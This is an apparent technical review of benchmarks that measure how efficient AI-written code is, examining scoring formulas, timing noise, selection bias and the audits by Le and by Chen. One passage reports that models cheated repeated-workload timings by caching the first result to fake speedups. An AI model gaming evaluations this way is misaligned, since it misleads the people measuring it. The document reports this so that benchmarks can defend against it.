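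A high efficient@k score is also harder to reach when the benchmark supplies more solutions per task. COFFE has one known solution for each function-level task and about 67 for each complete program. Peng and colleagues conclude that models write less efficient code for complete programs, but on those tasks the models have to beat the best of many solutions. Using one randomly chosen solution for each complete program would make the scores for the two kinds of task more comparable.

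### Beyond

Mercury's *Beyond* score places a program between the slowest and the fastest collected solution. If the slowest takes t_max and the fastest t_min, a correct program with runtime t scores

(t_max − t) / (t_max − t_min)

with scores below 0 raised to 0 and scores above 1 lowered to 1. A failed program gets 0. The benchmark averages over all tasks and samples.

Du and colleagues describe the score as a percentile, the share of solutions that a program beats. The formula gives this share only if the runtimes are evenly spread, an assumption they acknowledge as a limitation. Suppose five solutions take 100, 110, 120, 130 and 1,000 ms. A program that takes 200 ms beats one of them, or 20%, but its Beyond score is 0.89, which would fall to 0 without the slowest solution.

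Timing noise matters most when the collected solutions are almost equally fast. If 18 copies of one program have measured runtimes from 91 to 109 ms, another copy scores 0.67 if its run takes 97 ms and 0.28 if it takes 104 ms. The difference between those scores is entirely noise, and a program has little chance of scoring 1 unless it is clearly faster than all the copies. When the slowest solution takes 50 times as long as the fastest, the same few milliseconds barely change the score. Re-timing only the generated programs would not correct errors in the fastest and slowest collected times, t_min and t_max, which affect every model's score on that task.

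### Selection by correctness

When two models solve different tasks, the one that solves more can look slower. Suppose model A solves ten easy tasks and model B solves the same ten plus ten hard ones.

| | Speedup on easy tasks | Speedup on hard tasks | Geometric mean over solved tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.0 | None solved | 1.0 |
| Model B | 1.1 | 0.5 | 0.74 |

Model B is faster on every task that both solve, yet its average is lower because it also solved the hard ones.

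COFFE's results for complete programs may reflect this selection effect. Mixtral solved 22.91% of the tasks with an average speedup of 1.43, the highest of any model, while DeepSeek V2 solved 89.94% with a speedup of 0.18. On efficient@1, which counts failed tasks as zero, DeepSeek V2 scored 41.09% and Mixtral 8.53%. Selection cannot fully explain the speedups, since GPT-4o solved 90.78% of the tasks with a speedup of 1.11, and one version of MagicCoder solved only 15.92% with a speedup of 0.14. A few very large speedups may also have raised some of the averages.

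COFFE's pass@1 and efficient@1 percentages may cover different sets of tasks. For complete programs, the pass@1 figures all correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 358, but the efficient@1 figures correspond to whole numbers out of 258. Peng and colleagues describe both as covering the full benchmark.

Giving failed programs a zero avoids rewarding a model for solving only easy tasks, but the score then mixes speed with correctness. Du and colleagues try to separate them by subtracting Beyond from the percentage of correct programs. This gap also depends on how many programs are correct, and a model that solves nothing has a gap of zero. The gap was 9.27 points for CodeLlama-7B and 18.50 for DeepSeekCoder-33B, which suggests that the larger model's code is much less efficient. However, dividing Beyond by the percentage of correct programs gives nearly equal average scores per correct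 program, 0.75 and 0.72 respectively, though these averages cover different tasks.

Liu and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of DeepSeekCoder-6.7B, which has extra training in following requests, had a DPS 19% higher than the base version's on the tasks both solved. When each version was scored on all the tasks it solved, the difference was 23%.

Comparing models only on tasks that every model solves leaves out those that only one can solve, which are often the hard ones where a good algorithm matters most. The shared set also shrinks as more models are compared. Comparing models in pairs keeps more tasks, but each pair has its own set, so model A can beat B, B can beat C, and C can beat A.

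Comparing models only on shared tasks still leaves some selection bias, because only correct programs are scored. Liu and colleagues average up to ten correct programs per task from each model. If a weaker model solves a task only when it writes a simple brute-force program, its failed attempts at a faster algorithm are left out of the average. Qiu and colleagues suggest that simple algorithms are easier to get right, which could also explain why GPT-4 solved more tasks than GPT-4 Turbo but had a lower eff@1.

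A useful report gives each model's pass rate on all tasks and the geometric mean speedup on the tasks both models solved. For tasks that only one model solved, it can separately list that model's speedups over the benchmark's baseline.

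## Checking whether function-level benchmarks detect faster code

A benchmark can reward faster code only if its measurements detect the difference in speed, and published results give some reason to doubt that they do. Le and colleagues cite a comparison on 298 LeetCode tasks that 20 models had all solved, in which the baselines averaged 74.16 ms and DeepSeek-V3's programs averaged 75.64 ms. The model's code may be no faster than the baselines, or it may be faster in ways the tests cannot show. A researcher can check by timing a program that should beat the baseline and seeing whether the benchmark's own tests show the improvement.

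### How six benchmarks measure

The run counts for the first four benchmarks in this table come from Le and colleagues.

| Benchmark | Metric | Runs per program | Isolation | Tasks and timing inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | Runtime, peak memory, memory over time | 1 | Same server for all programs | LeetCode; generators written by ChatGPT |
| Mercury | Runtime | 1 | Fixed share of a processor core | LeetCode; generators written by a GPT model |
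| Enamel | Runtime | 6 | Not given with the scoring method | HumanEval; generators strengthened by a human expert |
| EvalPerf | Instruction count | 5 | Desktop with no unnecessary processes | HumanEval+ and MBPP+; generators written by DeepSeekCoder-33B |
| COFFE | Instruction count | 12, minus the highest and lowest | Docker containers on one server | Four collections; expressions and generators written by a model |
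| EffiBench-X | Runtime, peak memory, memory over time | Not given with the metrics | Docker containers on separate physical cores | An extension of EffiBench to six languages |

EffiBench and Mercury, the two benchmarks that time each program once, may also have the weakest inputs. Qiu and colleagues found that the tests in both are mostly random, and random inputs seldom trigger an algorithm's worst case.

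COFFE's tasks may leave less room for improvement than its stress inputs suggest. Peng and colleagues dropped every complete-program task that none of 14 models could solve, and from the APPS collection they kept 300 tasks that more of the models had solved. Efficient code for such tasks may also be easier for models to write.

### The audit of July 2026

Le and colleagues audited EffiBench, Enamel, EvalPerf and Mercury, which contain 1,538 tasks in total. For each task, they compared the baseline with a reference solution that should be faster. The reference is a program by GPT-3.5 Turbo in EffiBench and a fast submission by a LeetCode user in Mercury. Le and colleagues describe the references in Enamel and EvalPerf as human-optimised versions of the baseline.

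They ran both programs 30 times on a desktop computer with a six-core Intel processor, one task at a time and with no other programs running. They then used a one-sided Mann-Whitney test (p < 0.05) to check whether the reference tended to take less time than the baseline. If the reference failed tests that the baseline passed, or if any run exceeded 300 seconds, they counted the task as non-significant.

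| Benchmark | Tasks | Reference significantly faster | Share | Large Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 1,000 | 56 | 5.60% | 56 |
| Enamel | 164 | 11 | 6.71% | 9 |
| EvalPerf | 118 | 16 | 13.56% | 16 |
| Mercury | 256 | 11 | 4.30% | 11 |
| All | 1,538 | 94 | 6.11% | 92 |

Where the reference was significantly faster, the average saving was also modest, between 6.6% and 27.1% of the runtime depending on the benchmark.

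EffiBench supplies about two thirds of the tasks, but its references are a poor test of whether it can detect faster code. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo's programs took on average over three times as long as the baselines, so there may have been few improvements to detect. But the overall result does not depend on EffiBench. On the other three benchmarks together, the reference was significantly faster on 38 of 538 tasks (7.1%).

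### What the references changed

To learn why most references were not faster, two of the auditors read the code for 308 of the 1,444 non-significant tasks. They classified each task independently, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.93 (1 is complete agreement), and resolved their disagreements in meetings.

In 99 of the 308 tasks, they found no difference between the reference and the baseline that should affect runtime. The two were identical in 15 of these tasks. In 80, the reference only renamed variables or rearranged the code, and in four it replaced hand-written code with an equivalent built-in function. The other 209 references contained a change that could plausibly save time. Of these, 183 used a different algorithm, such as dynamic programming instead of brute force, and 26 used a different data structure.

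One of the 209 is Enamel's task 40, which is to check whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The baseline tries every triple in three nested loops, which is O(n³). The reference goes through pairs and uses a set to look up the third number, which is O(n²). Le and colleagues report that the longest list in the tests has six numbers. At that length, the baseline checks at most 20 triples and the reference makes at most 14 lookups, each of which takes longer than an addition and a comparison. With 1,000 numbers, the maximums would be about 166 million triples and 0.5 million lookups.

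Task 97 from MBPP, which EvalPerf includes, is a similar case. The baseline searches the whole list for every element to count how often it occurs, while the reference counts all the elements in one pass. According to Le and colleagues, the tests contain only small lists.

The number 209 probably overstates the hidden improvements. The auditors judged whether a change could affect runtime, but a different algorithm can also be slower, especially when GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote it. But they may also have missed some small gains, because they counted using built-in functions as having no effect. In Python, a built-in such as `sum` usually runs faster than a hand-written loop because it is compiled code. Qiu and colleagues treat such changes as real optimisations. On a task that asks for the number of uppercase vowels at even positions, half of the models they tested wrote correct code, but the average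 efficiency score was only 0.03, because a fast solution needs an unusual built-in function.

The share of references without a useful change also differs between benchmarks. Le and colleagues' figures imply 62 of 200 sampled tasks for EffiBench, 15 of 33 for Enamel, 5 of 24 for EvalPerf and 17 of 51 for Mercury. Enamel's share is surprisingly high, given that an expert wrote its references to be fast.

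Le and colleagues then used DeepSeek-V3.1 and GPT-4o to classify the remaining 1,136 tasks. DeepSeek-V3.1 labeled 76% of them as containing a change that could affect runtime, and GPT-4o labeled 74%, compared with 68% in the manual sample. The models' agreement with the human labels was substantial (kappas of 0.72 and 0.75) but clearly lower than the agreement between the two humans.

### New tests for the same programs

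If the inputs are too small, better tests should reveal more of the improvements. Le and colleagues generated new tests using a language model in three roles. The generator reads the task and the baseline's code and writes ten tests, in two batches of five, with inputs meant to make inefficient code run longer. The system runs each batch on the baseline. When a test fails, the diagnostician summarises the error and the repairer corrects the test, up to three times per batch. After further rounds on the full set, the system discards any test that still fails.

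In EffiBench's task 3, for example, a program must find the longest substring without a repeated character. The original strings have at most ten characters, while the new ones have up to a million. Both programs take linear time, so the new test shows a difference in the constant factor rather than in growth rate.

The auditors applied the new tests to 1,345 tasks: the 209 with a plausible improvement and the 1,136 that only the models had classified. They also generated tests with COFFE's method. The table gives the number of tasks on which the reference was now significantly faster.

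| Benchmark | Tasks | New method, DeepSeek-V3.1 | New method, GPT-4o | COFFE's method, DeepSeek-V3.1 | COFFE's method, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EffiBench | 882 | 159 | 178 | 18 | 0 |
| Enamel | 138 | 86 | 82 | 0 | 0 |
| EvalPerf | 97 | 37 | 38 | 0 | 6 |
| Mercury | 228 | 41 | 44 | 9 | 0 |
| All | 1,345 | 323 (24.0%) | 342 (25.4%) | 27 (2.0%) | 6 (0.45%) |

These effects were all large. The quality of the references also seems to matter, since the new tests showed an improvement on about 60% of Enamel's tasks but only 18% to 20% of EffiBench's.

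The overall rate of 24% to 25% includes roughly 270 to 300 tasks in which the two models identified no useful change. Without them, the rate would be about 30% to 33%. Among the 209 tasks that the auditors examined by hand, the rate was 45% with DeepSeek-V3.1's tests and 49% with GPT-4o's. Either the new tests still miss many improvements, or many of the changes save no time.

Some failures come from the way the system writes tests. In one MBPP task, the baseline's main function calls a helper that does most of the computation. The model wrote its tests for the helper, which does not exist in the reference, so the reference failed them all. The model also looked only for inputs that slow the baseline down, so a successful test shows that the reference is faster on some large inputs, but not that it is faster in general.

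The comparison with COFFE's method is questionable. If its inputs were merely too weak to separate the programs, about 5% of the tests, or 67 tasks, would still be significant by chance. Le and colleagues found 27 with one model and 6 with the other, so in most cases the reference must have been slower than the baseline, or have failed or timed out. Peng and colleagues found that their stress tests increased the differences in instruction count between generated functions, so the low rates may be due more to how Le and colleagues applied the method than to its inputs.

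### Too few small effects

By the same calculation, about 77 of the 1,538 tests behind the main result would be significant by chance if every reference were exactly as fast as its baseline. Le and colleagues found 94, which is not much higher, but the effect sizes show that these are not chance results. With 30 independent runs of each of two equally fast programs, Cliff's delta has a standard deviation of about 0.15 and reaches 0.474, the threshold for a large effect, in only about one comparison in 1,200.

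| Size of a significant effect | Expected if all programs were equally fast | Found |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 55 | 1 |
| Medium | 20 | 1 |
| Large | 1 | 92 |

The 92 large effects reflect real differences in runtime or a consistent measurement bias. The small and medium effects are harder to explain, because there are only two and there should be many more. If the runs were independent, this suggests that about 40 tasks, and very probably fewer than 150, had equally fast programs and valid runs. Most of these tasks could have had identical programs, since the manual sample implies that about 70 tasks did.

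On most of the other tasks, the reference may have been slower. Better algorithms often have more fixed overhead, so a reference that builds a set can be slower than three nested loops on six numbers. When noise is low, such a reference is slower in nearly every run, and the one-sided test gives a p-value close to 1. Le and colleagues report that the p-values for whole benchmarks were often close to 1, which fits this explanation.

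Failed runs could account for many more of the non-significant tasks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo solved fewer than half of EffiBench's tasks. If its failed programs served as references, several hundred tasks were already non-significant before timing. Le and colleagues do not report how many references failed or timed out.

The same gap appears for stronger models, where failures are a less likely explanation. On the 164 Enamel tasks, which are easy for a model like Claude Sonnet 4.5, 10 of its programs were significantly faster than the baselines, all with large effects. If its other programs had been about as fast as the baselines, about eight small or medium effects should have appeared by chance. Claude's programs may have been slower on tiny inputs, perhaps because they contain extra checks. The harness may also have made the baseline look faster, for example by always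 running it first on a processor that slows down as it warms up. The auditors do not state the order of the runs.

Le and colleagues describe the 1,444 tasks as showing no significant difference in runtime. Because the test was one-sided, they can conclude only that it did not show the reference to be faster. Four separate counts would settle most of these questions: references that were significantly faster, significantly slower, not clearly different, and invalid because of a failure or timeout.

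### Which inputs did the auditors run?

Le and colleagues say they used each benchmark's own tests. For Enamel and EvalPerf, this is hard to reconcile with the small inputs they describe, because both benchmarks come with stress inputs.

Liu and colleagues describe 121 EvalPerf tasks in their paper, while the audit lists 118, probably because the auditors used the released dataset. The paper used an early version of MBPP+, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of evalplus*, which reproduces the release notes of the software that includes EvalPerf. The maintainers later removed broken tasks from MBPP+, reducing it from 399 to 378 tasks, and EvalPerf lost a few tasks as a result. EvalPlus, the project behind the software, dates the release with EvalPerf to October 2024.

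According to the same release notes, however, EvalPerf's evaluator runs each program on a "performance-challenging" input. Liu and colleagues chose the inputs and tasks so that the sampled solutions would differ clearly. Small lists for task 97 would be surprising in such a dataset but normal in the correctness tests of MBPP+. A harness that loaded the tests from HumanEval+ and MBPP+ instead of EvalPerf's own inputs would produce this mismatch. Yet Le and colleagues suggest that EvalPerf's higher detection rate may come from its computationally demanding inputs, so they apparently believed they were using those inputs.

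Even with the stress inputs, some EvalPerf references might not beat the human-written baseline. Liu and colleagues took the references from solutions sampled from language models, and the baseline may be as fast as the best of these. The audit, however, describes the references as human-optimised, so it is unclear which programs the auditors compared.

The discrepancy is greater for Enamel. The audit lists all 164 HumanEval tasks, but Qiu and colleagues left out 22 whose runtimes are so short that hardware fluctuations dominate. The extra tasks could partly explain the high share of references without a useful change, but not the low detection rate, which would be only 7.7% even if all 11 significant results came from the other 142 tasks.

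Enamel's results suggest a much higher rate. Even among the improved solutions in HumanEval+, 27 exceeded the time limit on Enamel's stress inputs, so they took more than twice as long as the reference. Thirty runs on a quiet desktop should easily detect a difference of that size. The improved solutions had an average efficiency score of 0.513, compared with 1 for the references. Even if the 27 slow solutions and the four incorrect ones all scored zero, the remaining 111 would average only about 0.66. Under Enamel's formula, a program with that score at a given level takes at least a third longer than the reference.

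Enamel also detects differences in speed among programs written by models. On 20 tasks where the choice of algorithm matters most, 69.2% of Claude 3 Haiku's programs were correct, but its efficiency score was only 0.149, or about 0.22 per correct program. Such a low score would be hard to explain if the tests contained only short lists.

The audit's time limit is another possible explanation. If the auditors did run Enamel's largest inputs, some baselines may have taken more than 300 seconds, and the timeout rule would have counted those very large improvements as non-significant. The time limit would not explain the lists of six numbers in task 40, which Qiu and colleagues present as one of their hard problems.

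The most likely explanation is that the auditors timed at least some Enamel and EvalPerf tasks on ordinary correctness tests. Their replication package contains the generated code and the measured runtimes, so this is easy to check. Most of EvalPerf's stress inputs require billions of instructions, so a typical run should take a substantial fraction of a second or more. If most of the recorded runtimes are below a few milliseconds, the auditors did not use the stress inputs.

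The auditors also measured runtime, whereas EvalPerf counts instructions. Even with the right inputs, their result would describe how well EvalPerf's tasks separate programs by runtime. Instruction counts might still detect differences that disappear in timing noise.

### The same models on old and new tests

Le and colleagues also compared the baselines with programs from three models, using the same programs first on the original tests and then on the new ones. The table shows the number of tasks, out of 1,538, on which each model's program was significantly faster than the baseline.

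| Model | Original tests | DeepSeek-V3.1's tests | GPT-4o's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 96 (6.2%) | 396 (25.7%) | 402 (26.1%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 150 (9.8%) | 680 (44.2%) | 698 (45.4%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80 (5.2%) | 274 (17.8%) | 262 (17.0%) |

The models rank in the same order on both sets of tests, but the gaps between them are larger on the new ones. Claude leads Gemini by less than 5 percentage points on the original tests and by 26 to 28 points on the new ones. Le and colleagues report the effect as 22.19%, which is the average increase, in percentage points, in the share of programs that were significantly faster when tested with DeepSeek-V3.1's tests. The share itself is higher, at about 29%.

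These results do not depend on which inputs the auditors used for Enamel and EvalPerf. On EffiBench and Mercury alone, Claude's programs were significantly faster on 128 of 1,256 tasks with the original tests, and on 559 or 578 with the new ones. The original tests must have failed to detect most of these improvements, although the new tests are biased against the baseline here too.

The figures also combine speed with correctness, because a program that fails a test cannot count as faster. This may explain why the two weaker models rank differently across benchmarks. With DeepSeek-V3.1's tests, Gemini led GPT-4o-mini on Enamel (56 tasks to 53) and EvalPerf (48 to 37) but trailed it on EffiBench (118 to 223). Le and colleagues suggest that Claude did best because it reasons at greater length before answering, but they did not test this. Without pass rates for each model, we cannot tell how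 much of Claude's lead comes from solving more tasks.

The manual analysis does not depend on the inputs either, since the auditors read the code. A reference identical to its baseline cannot show that a task has room for improvement, whatever the tests. Benchmark makers can find such cases by comparing the files, and most of the others by timing each reference against its baseline before they publish.

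A published tie between a model and the baseline on EffiBench or Mercury is therefore weak evidence that the two are equally efficient. Extending this conclusion to Enamel and EvalPerf would require repeating the audit with their stress inputs. The audit did not test any tasks from COFFE or EffiBench-X.

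## Checking whether repository-level benchmarks hold across machines

Many references in function-level benchmarks are no faster than their baselines. Repository-level benchmarks start from changes that developers made to speed up their own code, so each task should have room for improvement. A *repository* holds a project's source files and their history. An *agent* is a language model that can search files, edit them and run commands over many steps. In each task, the agent receives the repository as it stood before the developers' change and returns a *patch*, a set of edits. The harness checks that the patched code still works, then times a workload on the old code, the code with the developers' patch (the expert patch) and the code with the agent's patch.

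The expert patch is the reference solution, and its speedup over the old code is the target. A patch that helped on one processor may help less on another with larger caches or different instructions. If the expert patch is no faster than the old code on the new machine, the task no longer has a speedup to aim for.

### Where the workloads come from

In *GSO*, Shetty, Jain and colleagues (2025) used a language model to find changes that seemed to improve performance and to write timing tests for them. They kept changes that were clearly faster on several tests and reviewed them by hand, which left 102 tasks from 10 projects. The agent sees one of the tests, but the harness runs all of them.

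*SWE-Perf* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has 140 tasks from nine projects. The agent gets a list of functions to speed up. The benchmark uses the projects' existing unit tests, which are short programs that developers write to check correctness. These tests take 0.28 seconds on average.

*SWE-fficiency* (Ma, Hashemi et al., 2025) uses workloads written by hand. Two of the researchers spent about 200 hours writing scripts for 1,041 changes, often adapting timings that developers had posted in their discussions. Of these, 498 tasks passed the final checks. The workloads take 4.47 seconds on average. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote workloads for the same expert patches, 47% of its workloads showed no significant speedup. A language model also wrote GSO's tests, but running them before selection removes most such failures.

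Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) audited all three benchmarks in July 2026 in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* GSO's validity rule in this table comes from their description.

| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workload | Tests written by a language model | Existing unit tests | Scripts written by the researchers |
| Repetitions | Not given with the method | 20, after three warm-up tests | Set for each task, for example 5, 200 or 10,000 |
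| Outliers | Not given with the method | Removed by interquartile range | No general filter |
| Rule for the expert patch | Speedup of at least 1.2 on each test (1.1 for some tasks with few tests) | Minimum gain above 5% on each test | Time saved exceeds two standard deviations |

When a benchmark repeats a workload, a model can cheat by writing a patch that stores the first result and reuses it, a problem that hardly arises with single functions. If the workload takes 1 second and the harness runs it ten times in one process, such a patch lowers the mean to 0.1 seconds, an apparent tenfold speedup, although the first call is no faster. Shetty and colleagues saw models do this when a test repeated its calls, so they moved the repetition outside the test script. Ma and colleagues reject patches that reuse results between timed runs.

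### How strict the three rules are

He and colleagues calculate SWE-Perf's minimum gain from 20 runs of each version. They first discard runs that lie far outside the middle half of the data. The upper limit in their formula has a minus sign where it presumably needs a plus, since the printed version would discard every run above the first quartile. They then reduce the old code's runtimes by 1%, 2%, 3% and so on, and use a one-sided Mann-Whitney test to check whether the patched code is still faster (p < 0.1). The minimum gain is the largest reduction that passes this test.

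In SWE-fficiency, a patch must reduce the mean runtime by more than two standard deviations of the patched code's runs. These are standard deviations of single runs rather than of the mean, so extra runs do not make the rule easier to meet. If those runs have a coefficient of variation of 5%, the speedup must exceed 1.10x.

The table below shows the true speedup an expert patch needs in order to pass about half of its replays. It assumes normally distributed noise with the same CV before and after the patch, and 20 independent runs per version for SWE-Perf.

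| CV of single runs | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.20 | 1.07 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 1.20 | 1.09 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 1.20 | 1.11 | 1.20 |
| 20% | 1.20 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

GSO has the strictest rule when timings vary little, and SWE-fficiency has the strictest when they are noisy. A patch with a steady speedup of 1.15 could pass in SWE-fficiency and fail in GSO, so the share of patches that pass does not show which benchmarks are more reliable.

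### Replaying 740 expert patches

Chen and colleagues ran all 740 expert patches on four types of Google Cloud machine, each with 64 virtual CPUs and 256 GB of memory. Two types had Intel processors and two had AMD, and Google introduced them between 2019 and 2025. Shetty and colleagues and Ma and colleagues had used the oldest type themselves. Three rounds on each type gave every patch 12 replays.

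| | GSO | SWE-Perf | SWE-fficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert patches | 102 | 140 | 498 |
| Ran successfully in all 12 replays | 98 | 138 | 498 |
| Beat the old code in all 12 | 91 | 48 | 470 |
| Met the original rule in all 12 | 39 (38%) | 11 (8%) | 411 (83%) |
| Median runtime change | −54.20% | −0.03% | −56.04% |
| Median standard deviation between replays, in percentage points | 3.81 | 1.41 | 2.41 |

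Six patches could not complete all their replays because of problems such as missing dependencies and a processor instruction that some machines lacked. Chen and colleagues reported these cases to the benchmarks' maintainers. The study used the benchmark versions that were public before April 30, 2026, so its counts may not apply to later revisions.

Most of GSO's losses come from patches that still make the code faster. At least 52 expert patches ran faster than the old code in all 12 replays but fell below the required speedup at least once. The median runtime change corresponds to a speedup of about 2.2, so the typical patch is well above the required speedup overall. But the requirement applies to each test separately, so a patch with speedups of 4 on one test and 1.15 on another would fail.

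GSO counts an agent's patch as successful if it is correct and reaches at least 95% of the expert patch's speed. If the expert patch's speedup is 1.15, the unchanged code runs at 87% of the expert patch's speed and fails, so a speedup of that size can still serve as a target. If the speedup shrinks to 1.04 on a new machine, the unchanged code reaches 96%, and an agent that changed nothing would succeed under the published definition.

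Shetty and colleagues had already compared three machine sizes and reported that GSO's success rate did not depend on the machine, although the raw speedups did. This is fairly weak evidence, because the agents in their main results solved fewer than 5% of the tasks on the first attempt, which left the rate little room to change.

### Why SWE-Perf's patches fail

SWE-Perf has the smallest variation between replays but the fewest valid patches. Chen and colleagues conclude that the main problem is how small the improvements are, rather than the noise. For 101 of the 138 patches that ran, the median change was within five percentage points of zero.

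The SWE-Perf figures are not directly comparable with those for the other benchmarks. For GSO and SWE-fficiency, Chen and colleagues converted measured speedups into runtime changes. For SWE-Perf, they reversed the sign of the benchmark's own significance-based score. This score, which He and colleagues call the minimum gain, is zero whenever a difference is not significant. A patch that saves 2% could therefore score zero in every replay, even if its timings varied. The median of −0.03% does not mean that the typical patch saves only 0.03% of the runtime, and 1.41 points probably understates the noise in the timings.

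Simply checking whether each patch ran faster than the old code still supports the conclusion. If a patch cut runtime by 10% on average, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points between replays, it would be faster in all 12 replays more than 99% of the time. Only 48 of SWE-Perf's 140 patches were faster in all 12. Those 48 are very likely real improvements, since a patch with no effect would be faster in 12 independent replays only once in 4,096 attempts.

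All 140 tasks had passed the 5% rule when He and colleagues built the benchmark. Chen and colleagues suggest that the unit tests may not put enough load on the code that the expert improved. The selection process may also have favoured lucky timings. He and colleagues first ran every unit test three times on each version and kept those that appeared at least 30% faster. After 20 runs per version, the average minimum gain in the final dataset was 10.85%. The minimum gain is deliberately cautious, but with a CV of 5%, a real saving of 30% would still produce a minimum gain of about 28%. The drop suggests that many of the early gains were partly noise, although the researchers also changed the containers from one processor core to five.

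Running a test twenty times in one session does not remove differences between sessions. Suppose each version's average runtime varies between sessions with a standard deviation of 3%. Among 10,000 tests whose code did not change, about 300 (3%) would then appear at least 8% faster, and that speedup is enough to pass SWE-Perf's rule if the runs within each session are steady. Timing the selected tests again on another day and dropping those that fail the rule would remove most of these false positives.

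### What it takes to pass 12 replays

Requiring a task to pass every replay is strict, because a task with a 95% chance of passing each independent replay passes all 12 only 54% of the time. If every task in a benchmark had the same chance, the audit's counts would correspond to per-replay pass rates of about 92% for GSO, 81% for SWE-Perf and 98% for SWE-fficiency. In reality, some patches probably pass almost always and others almost never.

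The replays are not fully independent either. A patch that needs an instruction the machine lacks fails all three rounds on that machine. If the result depended only on the machine type, a task with a 95% chance of passing on each type would pass on all of them 81% of the time.

The number of tests per task also affects the pass rate. A SWE-fficiency task has one workload and must pass 12 timing checks, while a SWE-Perf task has about eight unit tests and must pass about 96. If each check had an independent 99% chance of success, a SWE-fficiency task would pass all of them 89% of the time and a SWE-Perf task only 38%. SWE-Perf's actual 8% is lower still, which again suggests weak improvements, but the larger number of checks explains part of the gap from SWE-fficiency's 83%.

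Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their criterion may reject usable tasks. They chose it to keep unstable targets out of their later analyses. It suits that purpose, but it overestimates how many tasks are broken. A looser criterion would require success in at least two of the three rounds on each machine type. A task with a 95% chance of passing each replay would then meet the criterion 97% of the time, while one with a 50% chance would meet it only 6% of the time. Listing each task's passes by machine type would also help distinguish patches that fail on one processor from those that fail at random.

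### SWE-fficiency's harmonic mean

For each task, Ma and colleagues divide the agent's speedup by the expert's to get a speedup ratio, SR. The old code's runtime cancels out, so for a correct patch SR is the expert's runtime divided by the agent's. The score over N tasks is the harmonic mean

N / (sum over tasks of 1 / max(SR, 0.001))

The paper confirms the floor of 0.001. If an agent matches the expert on 99 of 100 tasks and scores only the floor on the other, its overall score is 100 / (99 + 1,000), or about 0.09.

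If a patch is empty or fails the tests, the benchmark scores it as if the project had kept its old code, so SR is 1 divided by the expert's speedup, subject to the same floor. A failure adds 2 to the sum if the expert's speedup was 2, but 1,000 if it was 1,000 or more. The largest expert speedup in the benchmark is about 249,000. Oddly, a correct patch that slows the code down can add more to the sum than a patch that fails the tests. If the expert's speedup is 2 and the agent's correct patch makes the code ten times slower, SR is 0.05 and the task adds 20 to the sum instead of the 2 for a failure.

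The harmonic mean does matter to someone who has to run every workload. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest score in Ma and colleagues' results, 0.225. If all the workloads took equally long with the expert patches, they would take about 4.4 times as long in total with Claude's patches, ignoring the effect of the floor.

The score is a poor guide to performance on a typical task. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 had a median SR of 0.986 and beat the expert on 212 of the 498 tasks. One task, with an SR of 0.00134, accounted for 33.6% of the sum. If the agent had matched the expert on that one task, its score would have been about 0.34. Across the eight agents in this part of the audit, the worst ten tasks accounted for between 58.5% and 82.8% of the sum.

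Unequal task weights limit how well timing noise averages out. A 10% timing error on Claude's worst task changes its score by about 3%, compared with about 0.02% if all tasks had equal weight.

Ma and colleagues report that scores vary by less than 0.5% between independent runs on the same hardware, and conclude that the ranking differences reflect real gaps in capability. The stability is plausible because they give each container its own processor cores and nearby memory, and keep Docker's background work on other cores. But each model made only one attempt at each task, and timing the same patches again does not show how much the score would change with another attempt. GPT-5 scored 0.157 and GPT-5.2 scored 0.148, which correspond to sums of about 3,170 and 3,360, where a lower sum is better. One more failure on a task with a very large expert speedup could add as much as 999 to GPT-5's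 sum and put it well behind GPT-5.2.

### Different rankings of the same models

Eight models appear on both the GSO and SWE-fficiency leaderboards, each with the same agent software, OpenHands. GSO's score is the percentage of tasks on which the agent succeeds. The last column shows SWE-fficiency's score as Chen and colleagues recalculated it, with a floor of 0.5 so that no task adds more than 2 to the sum.

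| Model | GSO score | GSO rank | SWE-fficiency score | SWE-fficiency rank | Rank with floor of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.18% | 1 | 0.155 | 3 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 27.45% | 2 | 0.148 | 4 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 26.47% | 3 | 0.225 | 1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.63% | 4 | 0.102 | 7 | 4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.71% | 5 | 0.116 | 5 | 7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.80% | 6 | 0.106 | 6 | 6 |
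| GPT-5 | 6.86% | 7 | 0.157 | 2 | 5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.92% | 8 | 0.031 | 8 | 8 |

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings disagree on nine of the 28 pairs of models. Two random orderings would agree at least this well about 14% of the time. When the floor is raised to 0.5, six of the eight SWE-fficiency ranks change, and only three pairs still disagree with GSO. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from a few tasks with very low ratios. Chen and colleagues chose 0.5 so that the largest penalty on one task would be about as large as the largest reward, and they do not propose it as the correct floor.

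They also applied GSO-style scoring to the SWE-fficiency results, giving one point for each task on which the agent reached the expert's speed. This reduced the disagreements with GSO from nine to six. When they applied the harmonic mean to GSO's results instead, the disagreements with SWE-fficiency's official ranking rose to 11. The scoring rule alone doesn't seem to explain the different rankings, since using the same rule on both benchmarks brought them closer in only one of the two cases. The tasks also differ, and with only eight models, a large change in one model's rank strongly affects these counts.

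On GSO, GPT-5.2 succeeded on 28 tasks and Claude Opus 4.5 on 27, so a different result for one patch near the 95% threshold could tie them, and different results for two could reverse their order. Because the threshold is below 100%, noise is less likely to make a patch fail when it is as fast as the expert's. If noise in the measured ratio has a standard deviation of 3%, an exact copy of the expert patch fails about 5% of the time, compared with 50% at a threshold of 100%.

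### Picking the best of ten submissions

Chen and colleagues also asked how many tasks no public agent had solved. For each of the 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks that had met the original rule in all 12 replays, they found the best patch among ten public submissions to that benchmark. The best patch beat the old code on 449 tasks and at least matched the expert on 384 (85.3%).

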